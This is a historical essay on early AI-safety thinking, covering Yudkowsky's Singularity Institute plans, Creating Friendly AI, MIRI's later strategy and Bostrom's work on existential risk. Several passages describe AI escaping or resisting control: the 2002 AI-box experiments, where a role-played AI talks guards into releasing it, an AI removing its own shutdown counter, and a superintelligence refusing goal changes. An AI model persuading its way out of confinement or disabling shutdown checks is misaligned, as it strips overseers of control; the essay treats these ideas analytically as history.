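Someone who wants to build superhuman AI needs one project to succeed. Someone who wants to prevent a disaster needs every project that could cause one to be careful. Suppose that there are ten such projects, and that each independently has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a disaster. The chance that all ten avoid it is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

A quiet group that made its own project perfectly safe would raise this only to $0.9^{9}$, or about 39 per cent. If it could persuade all ten projects to reach 99 per cent, the figure would be $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 per cent, but the others would first have to have heard of it.

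The change of aim also turns several of the Plan's enemies into possible allies. Yudkowsky worried about how Greenpeace, politicians and truck drivers who had lost their jobs to machines would react, but they might gladly support a campaign for caution. Someone who wanted AI developers to slow down might see the "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill", a threat to anyone in a hurry, as a success. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who worried about the dangers of AI, later raised them publicly. His web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse* lists two letters he wrote to the New York Times on the subject in the summer of 2017, one of which the paper printed.

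Keeping quiet could still make sense if the first superhuman AI were able to prevent all later disasters. Yudkowsky assumed something like this in the Plan, where he defined the goal as the existence of at least one superhuman mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". On that assumption, a small team would need only to get there first with a safe design. But one project would have to leave all the others behind, which Hanson and Sandberg had doubted in 1998. The design would also have to be right the first time, and a team that avoids attention has fewer people to point out its mistakes.

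A group that wanted to prevent disaster also had reason to withhold the details of how to build superhuman AI while telling everyone why they should be careful. Anyone who announces that superhuman AI would bring unlimited power is advertising it as well as warning about it, which might encourage the arms race Vinge had feared.

By 2001 Yudkowsky was partly working on preventing harm from AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked whether a superhuman AI would be helpful or hostile and described how to design a benevolent one. He published it openly, so other builders could use it. But when he revised the *Principles* that April, he still thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He even argued that if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, himself included, creating one might still be a goal worth sharing,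 because dying that way seemed to him less pointless than dying of old age or in a nanotechnological war.

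## Working on the problem in a small private team

The Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, says in its own history that its founders set it up in 2000 to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The Plan of January 2000 had relied on a new software industry. On 1 September, five weeks after the institute was founded, Yudkowsky declared large parts of the plan obsolete, according to Timelines Wiki. He had rewritten his AI design that spring and now thought a private team could build a seed AI by itself. The institute kept one part of the older plan for a while, a programming language for writing AI called Flare, which it began work on in July 2001 and cancelled in 2003.

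A team needs much less money than an industry, so a few donors could keep it going. Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) supported the institute in its early years, when it was based near Atlanta. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began matching other people's gifts at the end of that year.

The institute had two or three main donors and only had to convince them. It therefore did not need a large fundraising campaign, but it also lacked one of the usual reasons to explain its work to outsiders.

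### Why any superintelligence would do

Yudkowsky expressed trust in smarter minds in Hanson's 1998 discussion. He had held this view since at least 1997, as he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs his argument for it, evidently with some pain.

He began by admitting that he did not know whether life has any meaning. If it has none, no outcome is better than any other, so it makes no difference whether anyone builds a superintelligence. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, and let D be how much better things would go with a superintelligence in that case. The expected gain from building one is then

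$$p \times D + (1 - p) \times 0 = pD$$

The second term vanishes however small p is, so he felt entitled to plan as though life certainly had meaning. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to work out what that meaning was, so he thought it sensible to build a mind that could. If someone objected that the machine would wipe out humanity, his answer was that either this was the right thing to do or nothing was right, in which case the objector had no grounds for complaint.

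The algebra is correct, but the argument leaves out the possibility that human life matters a great deal to humans and not at all to a machine, however intelligent. In that case D is a huge negative number. Yudkowsky overlooked this because he assumed that a true moral claim would motivate any mind that understood it. He had admitted the danger in 1998, but his argument gave him an excuse not to think about it.

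By his later account, Yudkowsky first adopted the idea of Friendly AI to give a superintelligence something to fall back on if it looked for the meaning of life and found none. He still thought this unlikely, but having a fallback let him doubt his old view of morality without concluding that the Singularity would be a disaster. His doubts about that view grew over the next two years.

### *Creating Friendly AI*

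The institute released a draft of Yudkowsky's long treatment of the subject in April 2001 and version 1.0 on 15 June. In *"Friendly AI" now open for commentary*, a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, he invited comments from academics and futurists and called the work the first specific proposal for designing a benevolent AI. He told the Extropians that he was circulating the draft "in the community first", which meant that many of its first readers already knew him and his ideas.

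Yudkowsky started from the requirement that a safety measure must not depend on the AI being stupid or misinformed, because an AI that improves itself would outgrow both. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force. The following year he tested a version of this assumption by playing an AI that tries to talk a human guard into releasing it. According to Timelines Wiki, the guards let him out in both of the 2002 experiments. Two experiments are a small sample, and Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so nobody else could learn from them how he persuaded the guards.

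The requirement ruled out most proposals of the time, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which force a robot to behave. Yudkowsky thought such proposals treated the AI as a resentful human. He argued that selfishness and the love of power are complicated products of evolution and would not appear in a program by accident. An AI would have only the goals its design gave it, so there would be no secret wishes for the programmers to suppress.

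He compared a Friendly AI to Gandhi, who was free to become cruel but would not have chosen to, because he cared about the people he would have hurt. An AI that wanted to be Friendly would judge any change to its own goals the same way and refuse the bad ones.

But an AI with slightly wrong goals would defend those too. Under Yudkowsky's remedy, "external reference semantics", the AI would treat whatever its programmers said about Friendliness as evidence of what Friendliness is, not as its definition. If a programmer typed in something mistaken and the AI took it as a definition, the mistake would become its goal, and a later correction would look like an attack on its goals. If the AI took the statement as evidence, the correction would be better evidence, and the AI would have a reason to accept it. A further feature, "causal validity semantics", would have the AI study how it came to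 have its goals, so that it could discover mistakes its programmers had never noticed.

Yudkowsky was now more modest about his own role than he had been in the Plan. When he asked himself who he was to decide what Friendliness is, he answered "Absolutely nobody!" Once the AI had matured, the programmers' opinions would carry no special weight, and the AI would draw on whatever people have in common when they form their moral views.

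The most practical proposal was "controlled ascent", which used a counter to track how many improvements the AI had made to itself since the programmers last checked it. At 50,000, the AI would stop trying to improve. If improvements kept accumulating anyway, it would save its state and shut down at 51,000, with an emergency shutdown at 51,050. Yudkowsky estimated that the AI would normally take about fifty days to reach 50,000, at 1,000 improvements a day. If it suddenly began making 10,000 an hour overnight, it would reach the limit in five hours, and the programmers would find it stopped the next morning.

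He recommended a counter like this for every self-improving program, even if its makers weren't trying to build a mind. But he called it a stopgap. An AI that could read its own code might mistake the shutdown for a bug and remove it, so it would eventually need to understand why growing without supervision could make it less Friendly. The counter also counts a trivial speed-up and a brilliant insight as one improvement each, which is a serious flaw if a few brilliant insights are enough for a rapid jump in intelligence.

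The institute condensed its advice to other developers into the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which it published the day before version 1.0. The most careful criticism came two years later from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), he objected that the recommendations used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous standards for applying them. He argued that a rich company could define these words however it liked and build an AI that served only itself.

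In his reply, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky admitted the theory was incomplete but did not think tighter definitions would solve the problem. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject deeply enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch.

### Selective support

*Creating Friendly AI* also discusses policy at length. Yudkowsky rejected regulation partly because he thought no inspector could check for Friendliness. He compared such regulation to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which is code divided into separate parts. Programmers who understood the idea would do it anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked modular. He expected Congress to end up with something like Asimov's laws, which would be easy to understand but useless.

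He rejected Joy's relinquishment as impossible. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, but Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough for there to be a "we". If it were, it could more easily end world hunger. He also worried that frightened people choose badly between risks. They may prefer a plan with a 95 per cent chance of running a 90 per cent risk of extinction, because it seems to offer a 5 per cent chance of complete safety, to a plan that certainly runs a 20 per cent risk. But the first plan is more than four times as dangerous:

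$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 85.5\%$$

This is a good warning about panic, but it supports his case only if building Friendly AI was the 20 per cent option, and he had no way to measure that.

Yudkowsky recommended "selective support", which means choosing the technology you prefer and helping it advance. This policy suits a group that almost nobody has heard of, because a single extra researcher does some good immediately, while a ban achieves little until its supporters have the political power to impose it. For the institute, selective support meant running its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to adopt the theory, and spreading the paper as widely as it could. The institute was therefore trying to persuade AI developers, though in January 2000 Yudkowsky had doubted that doing so was worth the controversy.

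### "Making HAL Your Pal"

Wired covered the draft in April 2001 in an article by Declan McCullagh, "Making HAL Your Pal", a reference to the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. McCullagh opened by saying that Yudkowsky had devoted his young life to an "undeniably unusual pursuit". Yudkowsky wrote to McCullagh about the article on 19 April, and McCullagh sent part of the letter to his mailing list as *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*.

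Yudkowsky liked the title and the summary but complained that there was too much about him. Readers learned about his history, who had invented the Singularity and what other people thought of it, but not what Friendly AI involved. He thought even one technical detail might have made a reader who knew some cognitive science want to know more. He blamed his own inexperience for part of this.

McCullagh had also quoted an AI researcher's opinion of the project. Yudkowsky did not object to this, but he remarked that a distinguished scientist's hostility neither proves nor disproves a controversial theory. Because the article did not explain the proposal, readers could not judge whether the researcher was right.

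Some of the hostility arose because the institute had no code. Yudkowsky protested that it said so everywhere and was begging for the money to start writing some, and he asked how the critics thought code gets written.

### "I'm not ready"

In the spring of 2001, Yudkowsky thought only a lack of money prevented him from starting. Within the next two years, he decided that he did not know how to build a safe AI and should not try until he did.

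In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky traces his change of mind to a science fiction story he never finished. In the story, a mindless physical effect forced the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He had already been comparing human intelligence with evolution, which has no foresight, and the effect gave him a third example of something that steers the world towards particular results. He concluded that the power to steer the future does not determine where it is steered, so a superintelligence given the wrong goal would pursue it as competently as the right one.

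When he looked back at his 1997 design with this in mind, he saw that it would have killed everyone. As far as the design made sense at all, the AI would have turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, including computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no purpose.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. He recalls that the hard part was saying "I'm not ready to write code". AI researchers respected people who had a program, or at least needed only funding to write one. They had no recognised place for someone who intended to build a mind, did not know how, and was trying to find out. He also noticed that people building AI feared their rivals more than their own mistakes. They could easily imagine reading in the newspaper that somebody else had got there first, but could not really imagine killing six billion people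 by accident. He had been the same, and had taken comfort in his project being the most careful one around, though even that might not be careful enough.

Yudkowsky was recalling these events about six years later, and he warns that he is not sure of their order or even the year. A commenter who had followed them remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. But letters from the time fit the general story. In April 2001 he was asking for money to begin programming, and in May 2003 he told Hibbard that the danger came from people who would destroy the world by accident because they did not understand what they were building.

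Yudkowsky's plan changed less than his beliefs did. In April 2003 he told the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was thinking of writing a book on rationality to attract talented people. He had first wanted a small private team because it could move quickly, but now he wanted one because he thought hardly anyone could be trusted to do the work correctly. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he criticizes his younger self for finding new justifications for the same old plan. A critic could fairly say the same of the older Yudkowsky, since he chose a small private team before he had his new reason for it, though that reason could still make the plan right.

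### From obscurity to a strategy

Yudkowsky came closest to connecting the institute's strategy with its obscurity in a December 2002 message that a reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quoted back to him. He wrote that he would like to see organisations work on making humans more intelligent, and would gladly hand over his ideas if anyone could find at least $100 million a year and deal with the regulators. But the institute worked on artificial intelligence, he wrote, because "humanity is simply not paying enough attention" and computers kept getting faster.

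He never wrote out the whole argument, but it is roughly this:

1. AI researchers will not listen to a warning about superhuman AI.
2. Persuading them would take longer than the time left.
3. A few able people can solve the problem by themselves.
4. Those people should therefore solve it, and not spend their time campaigning.

Plenty of evidence supported the first premise. AI researchers had professional reasons to avoid the subject, and the press preferred to write about Yudkowsky. He wrote in 2001 that he would be "very surprised" if his theory swept away everyone's old ideas about robots. But he had hardly tried the usual ways of telling researchers about new work. He had put a very long document on a website and announced it mostly to people who already knew him.

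*Creating Friendly AI* also got some response. Goertzel, who was chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. Hibbard read it closely enough to find specific faults. Yudkowsky recalls persuading one would-be AI builder, who hoped to create a mind by evolving programs, that he had to think about Friendliness. These people were on the edge of the field, so their responses don't prove that its leaders would have listened. But the evidence in 2001 showed only that the leaders had not listened yet, and the argument needs a stronger claim than that. In 2008 a hostile commenter told Yudkowsky that researchers were ignoring him because his method was "vague to the point of uselessness". If that was even partly true, he could have done something about it.

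The second premise depends on when the Singularity would come. In October 2001 Yudkowsky thought it would most likely come in 2008–2010, which left seven to nine years. A student who started university that autumn might barely have finished a doctorate by then. If he was right about the date, a campaign to change an academic field would have been too slow. It would be unfair to blame him for not knowing that there was far more time, but he could have known that his estimate was shaky, because nobody knew how to build the machine and the date Good had predicted had passed the year before.

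He also had his own reason to care how long AI took. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he described the intelligence needed to build AI as starting far above human ability and slowly falling as computers get faster. The most capable project would therefore get AI first. If that happened early, its members would be brilliant, and he hoped that people that brilliant would be able to make their AI Friendly. But faster computers do not make Friendliness any easier to understand, so eventually people who were merely competent could build an AI that they could not make safe.

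If money mattered more than brilliance by then, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how widely AI researchers accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects, but not a hundred, if there were a great excess of computing power. By his reasoning, a small team was the better choice if AI came soon, and a campaign was better if it came late. A group unsure of the date therefore had reason to put serious effort into both.

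Hibbard wrote in 2003 that the most powerful AIs would run on the five-billion-dollar computers of wealthy organisations, not on the five-thousand-dollar computers on researchers' desks, and that the dangerous ones would have close personal relations with huge numbers of people. Both predictions fit the leading AI companies of 2026 rather well. Yudkowsky answered that large computers were dangerous because they let people build AI without understanding it. That was a reasonable worry, but it was also a reason to doubt that a small team with hardly any money would build AI first.

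The third premise looked more attractive in 2001 than it does today. Theorists do sometimes solve hard problems alone or in small groups, and since almost nobody else was working on this one, each new person might make a large difference. Yudkowsky also predicted that even a hurried project would spend less than a tenth of its programming hours on Friendliness. But a team that meant to use its own solution also had to do the rest of the work, and finish it before anyone else. The institute had no working program to offer as evidence that it could do this.

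Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, made a related objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on doing that first would probably lose the race. He added that a team without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things about making an AI safe. One reader replied that there is no point in reaching a disaster sooner. Another suggested that if the institute finished its theory just as someone else finished an AI, the two might be combined.

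The second reply shows why the conclusion does not follow even if a few people can solve the problem. Suppose the institute has a 50 per cent chance of solving Friendliness in time, and a 10 per cent chance of building the first AI. If it can rely only on itself, its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that whoever else gets there first would use its solution. The chance becomes

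$$0.5 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3) = 18.5\%$$

The numbers are invented, but unless the small team is very likely to win the race, most of the value of its work depends on whether other people are willing to use it. Yudkowsky saw this in 2001, when he wanted to win over other projects. But in 2003 he told Hibbard that he would be astonished to get the method across even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly, and that he had little or no hope for those who were only "casually agreeable".

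He gave McCullagh a better defence than any of the premises when he said he was doing this because it offered the greatest available chance of success, not necessarily because he expected to succeed. This is the right standard, and a plan with a small chance of success can meet it. But applying it requires comparing the alternatives fairly, and he had dismissed regulation and public campaigns for caution largely by predicting that other people would handle them stupidly.

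### Karnofsky's critique and MIRI's own verdict

GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, gave the institute its most thorough outside review. In 2010, GiveWell decided that the institute was not a strong giving opportunity. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, wrote that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued, and that the work might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He also doubted that the institute's structure and staff suited the task.

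Some supporters said the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky rejected this argument and pointed out that the institute's representatives did too. The representatives wanted people to support the institute only if it had strong arguments and was well run.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in 2011, read a draft, and Karnofsky printed his comment at the top of the critique. Muehlhauser generally agreed that each complaint was either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or incorrect but one that the institute had not clearly answered in writing. He put Karnofsky's point about "tool" AI among the unanswered ones. A tool AI works out an answer and shows it to people, as a route planner does, but takes no action itself. Muehlhauser later published a longer reply, which still maintained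 that the institute was an important place to give money.

The concession about clear writing matters more here than the one about competence, since plenty of small charities are badly run. After twelve years, a sympathetic director agreed that an outsider who wanted to check the institute's case could not find all of it clearly set out. That makes it harder to blame AI researchers' indifference on prejudice. A team that expects to solve a problem by itself has little reason to write for people who disagree with it, and this seems to have hurt the institute.

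Muehlhauser's successors spent far more on research than the early institute had, and in 2018 they began keeping much of it private by default. Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, wrote in 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) quotes him in its strategy update, which ranks policy and communication above research for the future.

MIRI now describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem, but says that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". It expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone knows how to align it, and human extinction to follow by default. Its priority is now to inform the world about this danger. Many AI researchers would dispute the forecast, but MIRI's admission that the technical problem remains unsolved is harder to dismiss, because MIRI had an incentive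 to judge its own work favourably.

The failure counts against the third premise, at least for the people who tried. A campaign begun in 2000 might not have done better, because the campaigners would have been just as unknown and would have had no impressive AI systems to point to. MIRI now calls for everyone to stop developing AI until someone solves the alignment problem. This is close to the relinquishment that Yudkowsky declared impossible in 2001 on the grounds that there was no "we" to carry it out.

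## Seeking standing among scientists and philosophers

While Yudkowsky was looking for a few brilliant programmers, Nick Bostrom was trying to get university scholars to treat the survival of humanity as an ordinary subject of research. They agreed on much of the argument, but Bostrom paid far more attention to what academics see before reading it, such as the journal, the author's university and the people thanked in the acknowledgments.

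### The World Transhumanist Association and its journal

Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. They wanted to free transhumanism from the "cultishness" that, as Bostrom later wrote, some critics had seen in its earlier gatherings. Bostrom wrote the association's first long document, a list of frequently asked questions, and more than fifty people commented on the drafts. Max More contributed to it, so the association was not a rebellion against the Extropians.

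The association was loosely organized until 2001, when Bostrom, then teaching at Yale, met the sociologist James Hughes and Mark Walker, a philosopher at the University of Toronto. Hughes became secretary, and the association soon had a constitution, legal status as a non-profit and a growing network of local groups. This took volunteers a lot of work and brought in members, but it did not give the association standing among academics, who were not obliged to respond to it just because it was formally organized.

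The association's one direct approach to academics was its online *Journal of Transhumanism*. Walker became editor early in 2001 and explained his plans in *Ruminations on the Journal of Transhumanism* (Walker, 2001). Contributors could take any position, but a law paper would have to meet the standards of law journals, and an engineering paper those of engineering journals. He also wanted survey articles explaining to scholars in each discipline how transhumanism related to their work. Even specialists in the theology of the Middle Ages could contribute, he suggested, because the thinkers they study had discussed the mind of God, which might shed light on superintelligence.

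The word "transhumanism" was an obstacle for Walker. He carefully avoided it when he gave a couple of papers at a congress of the Canadian Philosophical Association, and when he mentioned it in private conversation afterwards, people lost interest. A friend at Toronto asked whether transhumanists dressed in women's clothing. Walker told these stories to the Extropians list on 23 July 2001, in *Re: Journal of Evolution and Technology*, to explain why the journal had just changed its name. The editorial board had considered several names and chosen the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, one of Bostrom's suggestions.

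Walker asked for a synonym for transhumanism that sounded less "new-agey". Yudkowsky offered nine phrases, including "ultratechnology", "future shock" and "recursively self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Russell Blackford, another subscriber, replied that some of these were the right jargon but others were more off-putting. Yudkowsky also asked, presumably as a joke, what was wrong with calling the journal the *Journal of the Forbidden Sciences*.

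The journal gave up almost nothing by changing its name, and its contents stayed much the same. The editor's announcement of the new name, *Journal of Evolution and Technology* (Walker, 2001), also advertised a new article by Hughes about cryonics. But scholars could now cite the journal without having to explain its old name, and eight months later it published Bostrom's best-known early paper on the dangers facing humanity.

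### The paper on existential risks

Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. He gave an example of each kind:

| Who is affected | Victims can recover | Victims cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | Death |
| A country or people | A recession | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

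He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He described four ways this could happen. In a "bang", a sudden disaster causes extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but can never become posthuman, meaning enhanced by technology far beyond present human abilities. In a "shriek", they do become posthuman, but only in a very narrow and undesirable way. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything we value.

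Bostrom's definition of existential risk included transhumanist ideas, although Walker had removed transhumanism from the journal's title. Most people would call a "bang", the sudden extinction of intelligent life from Earth, the end of the world. In a "crunch", humanity survives but permanently loses the chance to become posthuman, which might not be a disaster at all to someone who is content for people to stay human.

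The paper's main argument does not depend on that part of the definition. Bostrom pointed out that people learned to handle wars, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, because these had happened many times and left survivors, whereas nobody can learn from an extinction. Brown and Duguid had trusted society to respond to new technologies as they arrived, and Bostrom's point is the best reason to doubt that it always can. Bostrom also noted that reducing an existential risk benefits everyone, including people in other countries and future generations who contribute nothing, so markets and governments will probably do too little. He complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks.

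Bostrom gave superintelligence one short paragraph in his discussion of bangs. He listed the bangs roughly in order of probability, and "badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. He referred readers to a draft of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* for further analysis. He thought it extremely unlikely that humans would be exterminated in a conventional war with robots of roughly human ability, the usual scenario in newspapers and films.

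Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He did not calculate this figure, and he gave no date by which the disaster would happen. Without a date, his estimate was harder to check or discredit than Yudkowsky's forecasts of the Singularity, which had dates, so anyone could later see that they were wrong.

Bostrom presented an early version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in April 2001. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a notice on Foresight's website, he asked for comments, as Yudkowsky did there for his own work that spring, and wondered whether the paper might become a Foresight white paper. In the final version, he thanked Hanson and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, but also Bill Joy, the philosopher Peter Singer and several anonymous referees. Yale's address appeared under the title.

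Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002) was peer reviewed, as Oxford University's online record states. But Bostrom had co-founded the association behind the journal and suggested the journal's name, so the referees' approval showed little about whether outsiders accepted his argument. Still, he now had a paper that strangers could cite, and people who cared about asteroids or germs but had never thought about AI could use its definition of existential risk.

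### Six pages on superintelligence

By 2003 Bostrom was at Oxford, and he gave AI a paper of its own. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, took only six pages of a conference volume to make an argument that can be put in four steps:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any goal, including making as many paperclips as possible.
2. It might be powerful enough to achieve its goal whatever anyone did to stop it.
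3. It would not choose to change its goal, because it would then be less likely to achieve the goal it has now.
4. Our whole future may therefore depend on the goal that its makers give it.

For the third step, Yudkowsky had used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse to become cruel. Bostrom's example was a friend, who would not want to become someone who hurts you. He called the point elementary but limited it to minds with one clearly defined top goal. Humans have many competing desires, so we might change in ways we would now dislike.

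Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* when he proposed that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness. He also wrote that a superintelligence locked inside a computer might talk its way out, and that there was "some preliminary experimental evidence" for this. The evidence was two experiments Yudkowsky ran in 2002, and he never published the conversations. Citing them in an academic paper made the evidence sound more solid than it was.

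The paper ends with advice that people who now associate Bostrom with warnings about AI may find surprising. He thought the overall risk was lowest if someone built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His reason was much like the one that had made Yudkowsky hurry in the 1990s. Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it comes first, and let *s* be the chance that superintelligence does. If superintelligence comes first and then protects us from nanotechnology, our chance of surviving both is

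$$1 - s$$

and if nanotechnology comes first, it is

$$(1 - n)(1 - s)$$

which is smaller whenever *n* is above zero. But the comparison assumes that *s* is the same in both cases. Suppose that *n* is 10 per cent, that *s* is 20 per cent if people hurry, and that some extra years of work would cut it to 10 per cent. Hurrying then gives an 80 per cent chance of survival, and waiting gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. "With great care" and "as soon as possible" can be in conflict, and Bostrom did not say how much delay the care was worth.

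His Oxford affiliation made the argument no more convincing than it had been on the mailing lists. But the paper was short and polite, and it did not ask anyone to fund a project to build the machine. A philosopher could read it and say exactly where they disagreed.

### An astronomer and a judge

Two men with far more standing than Bostrom also published warnings about catastrophe at this time. One was Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees recalls that he called his 2003 book *Our Final Century?*, but his publisher removed the question mark and the American publishers changed the title to *Our Final Hour*. Bostrom (2009) counted it among three serious books on the subject and reported that Rees gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the century. Rees had written about the odds for "our present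 civilisation on Earth", however, and some people could survive its collapse.

Rees discussed superhuman machines only briefly. He accepted that a machine cleverer than people might design still cleverer ones, but he considered this much more speculative than the danger from biology. Overcoming Bias' *On the Future by Rees* quotes him recalling that in 2003 he worried about "bio error or bio terror", meaning a laboratory accident or an attack with germs. He had bet publicly that one such event would cause a million casualties by 2020.

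Richard Posner, a judge on the federal appeals court in Chicago and one of America's most influential legal scholars, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* with Oxford University Press in 2004. He too discussed AI, but he gave more detailed treatment to asteroids, global warming, bioterrorism, and the possibility that a particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. He compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. This method suits asteroids well, because astronomers can estimate how often they strike by counting craters. There was no similar record for self-improving AI, and nobody could name a precaution with a known cost.

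Rees and Posner did not need the mailing lists to learn about superhuman machines, since Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy had already written about them for a wide audience. The two men made the general subject of human extinction more respectable, but relatively little of that respectability extended to AI. Their books helped Bostrom, who had written about the general subject, more than they helped Yudkowsky, whose whole case was about AI.

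### An institute at Oxford

Bostrom had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough 2025), the philosopher Julian Savulescu told him that James Martin planned to fund research on the future at the university. Martin had made his fortune in computing and written more than a hundred books. Bostrom put his case to the university's fundraising office. A story later circulated at his institute that he had sat next to Martin at a dinner and left him "blown away", but Bostrom remembers no single turning point.

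Guinnessy (2005) reported in *Oxford tackles the future* that Martin gave £60 million that June, though Ough puts the gift at more than £70 million. The gift created a school for interdisciplinary research on subjects from global warming to shorter working hours. Martin already thought much as Bostrom did. In *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*, a notice from the European Commission's research news service, CORDIS, he speaks of risks that "could threaten the future of humanity itself".

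A small part of Martin's gift to Oxford paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005 with enough to fund a few people for three years. Its direct funding ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. Bostrom had found something close to the very rich donor Yudkowsky hoped for in 2000. Bostrom's job at Oxford got him a hearing, because Martin was giving to the university and not to transhumanists.

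In return, the institute had to behave like part of a university. Sandberg (2024), a history by one of its first researchers titled *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic. With only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, the institute produced forty journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, about two a month, as well as five books and dozens of chapters and articles. Much of this was about the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory, because the European Union was funding a project on it. Bostrom admitted that chasing academic grants forced the researchers to do some work less relevant to the problems they cared about.

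The institute's members worried about AI, but it did not become a core part of their academic research until about 2010, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing began to outgrow the rest. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. This was very slow by the standard of Yudkowsky's earlier forecast, which put the Singularity in 2008–2010.

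Oxford also restricted whom the institute could employ. Faculty members sat on its appointment panels, and Sandberg writes that it was impossible to hire anyone without a conventional academic background, so Yudkowsky could hardly have got a job there, however highly Bostrom thought of him. Even small payments took a lot of work. Ough reports that the administrators jokingly defined "one Oxford" as the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after everybody had approved it.

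In return, Oxford gave the institute's members academic contacts and some protection from ridicule. Bostrom and Sandberg lodged with Derek Parfit, one of the most important moral philosophers of his time. In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reprints, Bostrom compares his colleagues to superheroes whose costumes "blend in with the scholarly gowns" and whose unusual proclivities are "shielded from ridicule". But relations with the philosophy faculty went bad, the university stopped the institute from hiring in late 2020, and the institute closed in April 2024. Sandberg partly blames the institute, which he thinks put too little effort into getting on with its neighbours.

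### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Although the institute could not employ Yudkowsky, Bostrom could publish his work. In 2008 Oxford University Press, one of the most respected academic publishers, released *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, wrote two chapters, one on the mental errors people make when they judge such risks and one on AI. They appeared alongside a foreword by Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and a chapter on public policy by Posner, a federal judge.

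The book had chapters on asteroids, volcanoes, plagues and nuclear war, written mostly by people who were already experts on them. A scientist who opened it to read about asteroids would see AI listed among the other dangers. The institute also held a conference on the subject in Oxford that year, and Yudkowsky spoke there. Sandberg considers the conference an important step in building an academic community around these risks. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later wrote a chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky), for a Cambridge handbook of AI.

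This was probably the most useful thing Bostrom's standing did for Yudkowsky, and it required little beyond the editing. But Oxford University Press didn't publish the book until seven years after the draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, and AI was only one of the many kinds of disaster it covered.

### The Singularity Summits and a change of name

The Singularity Institute had meanwhile found it quicker to invite people with standing to give talks. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006, with support from Peter Thiel. Hofstadter and Kurzweil, who had both taken part in Stanford's symposium on spiritual robots in 2000, spoke again, joined this time by Bostrom, More and Yudkowsky. Sebastian Thrun, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, also spoke; his team had won the robot race across the Nevada desert the previous autumn.

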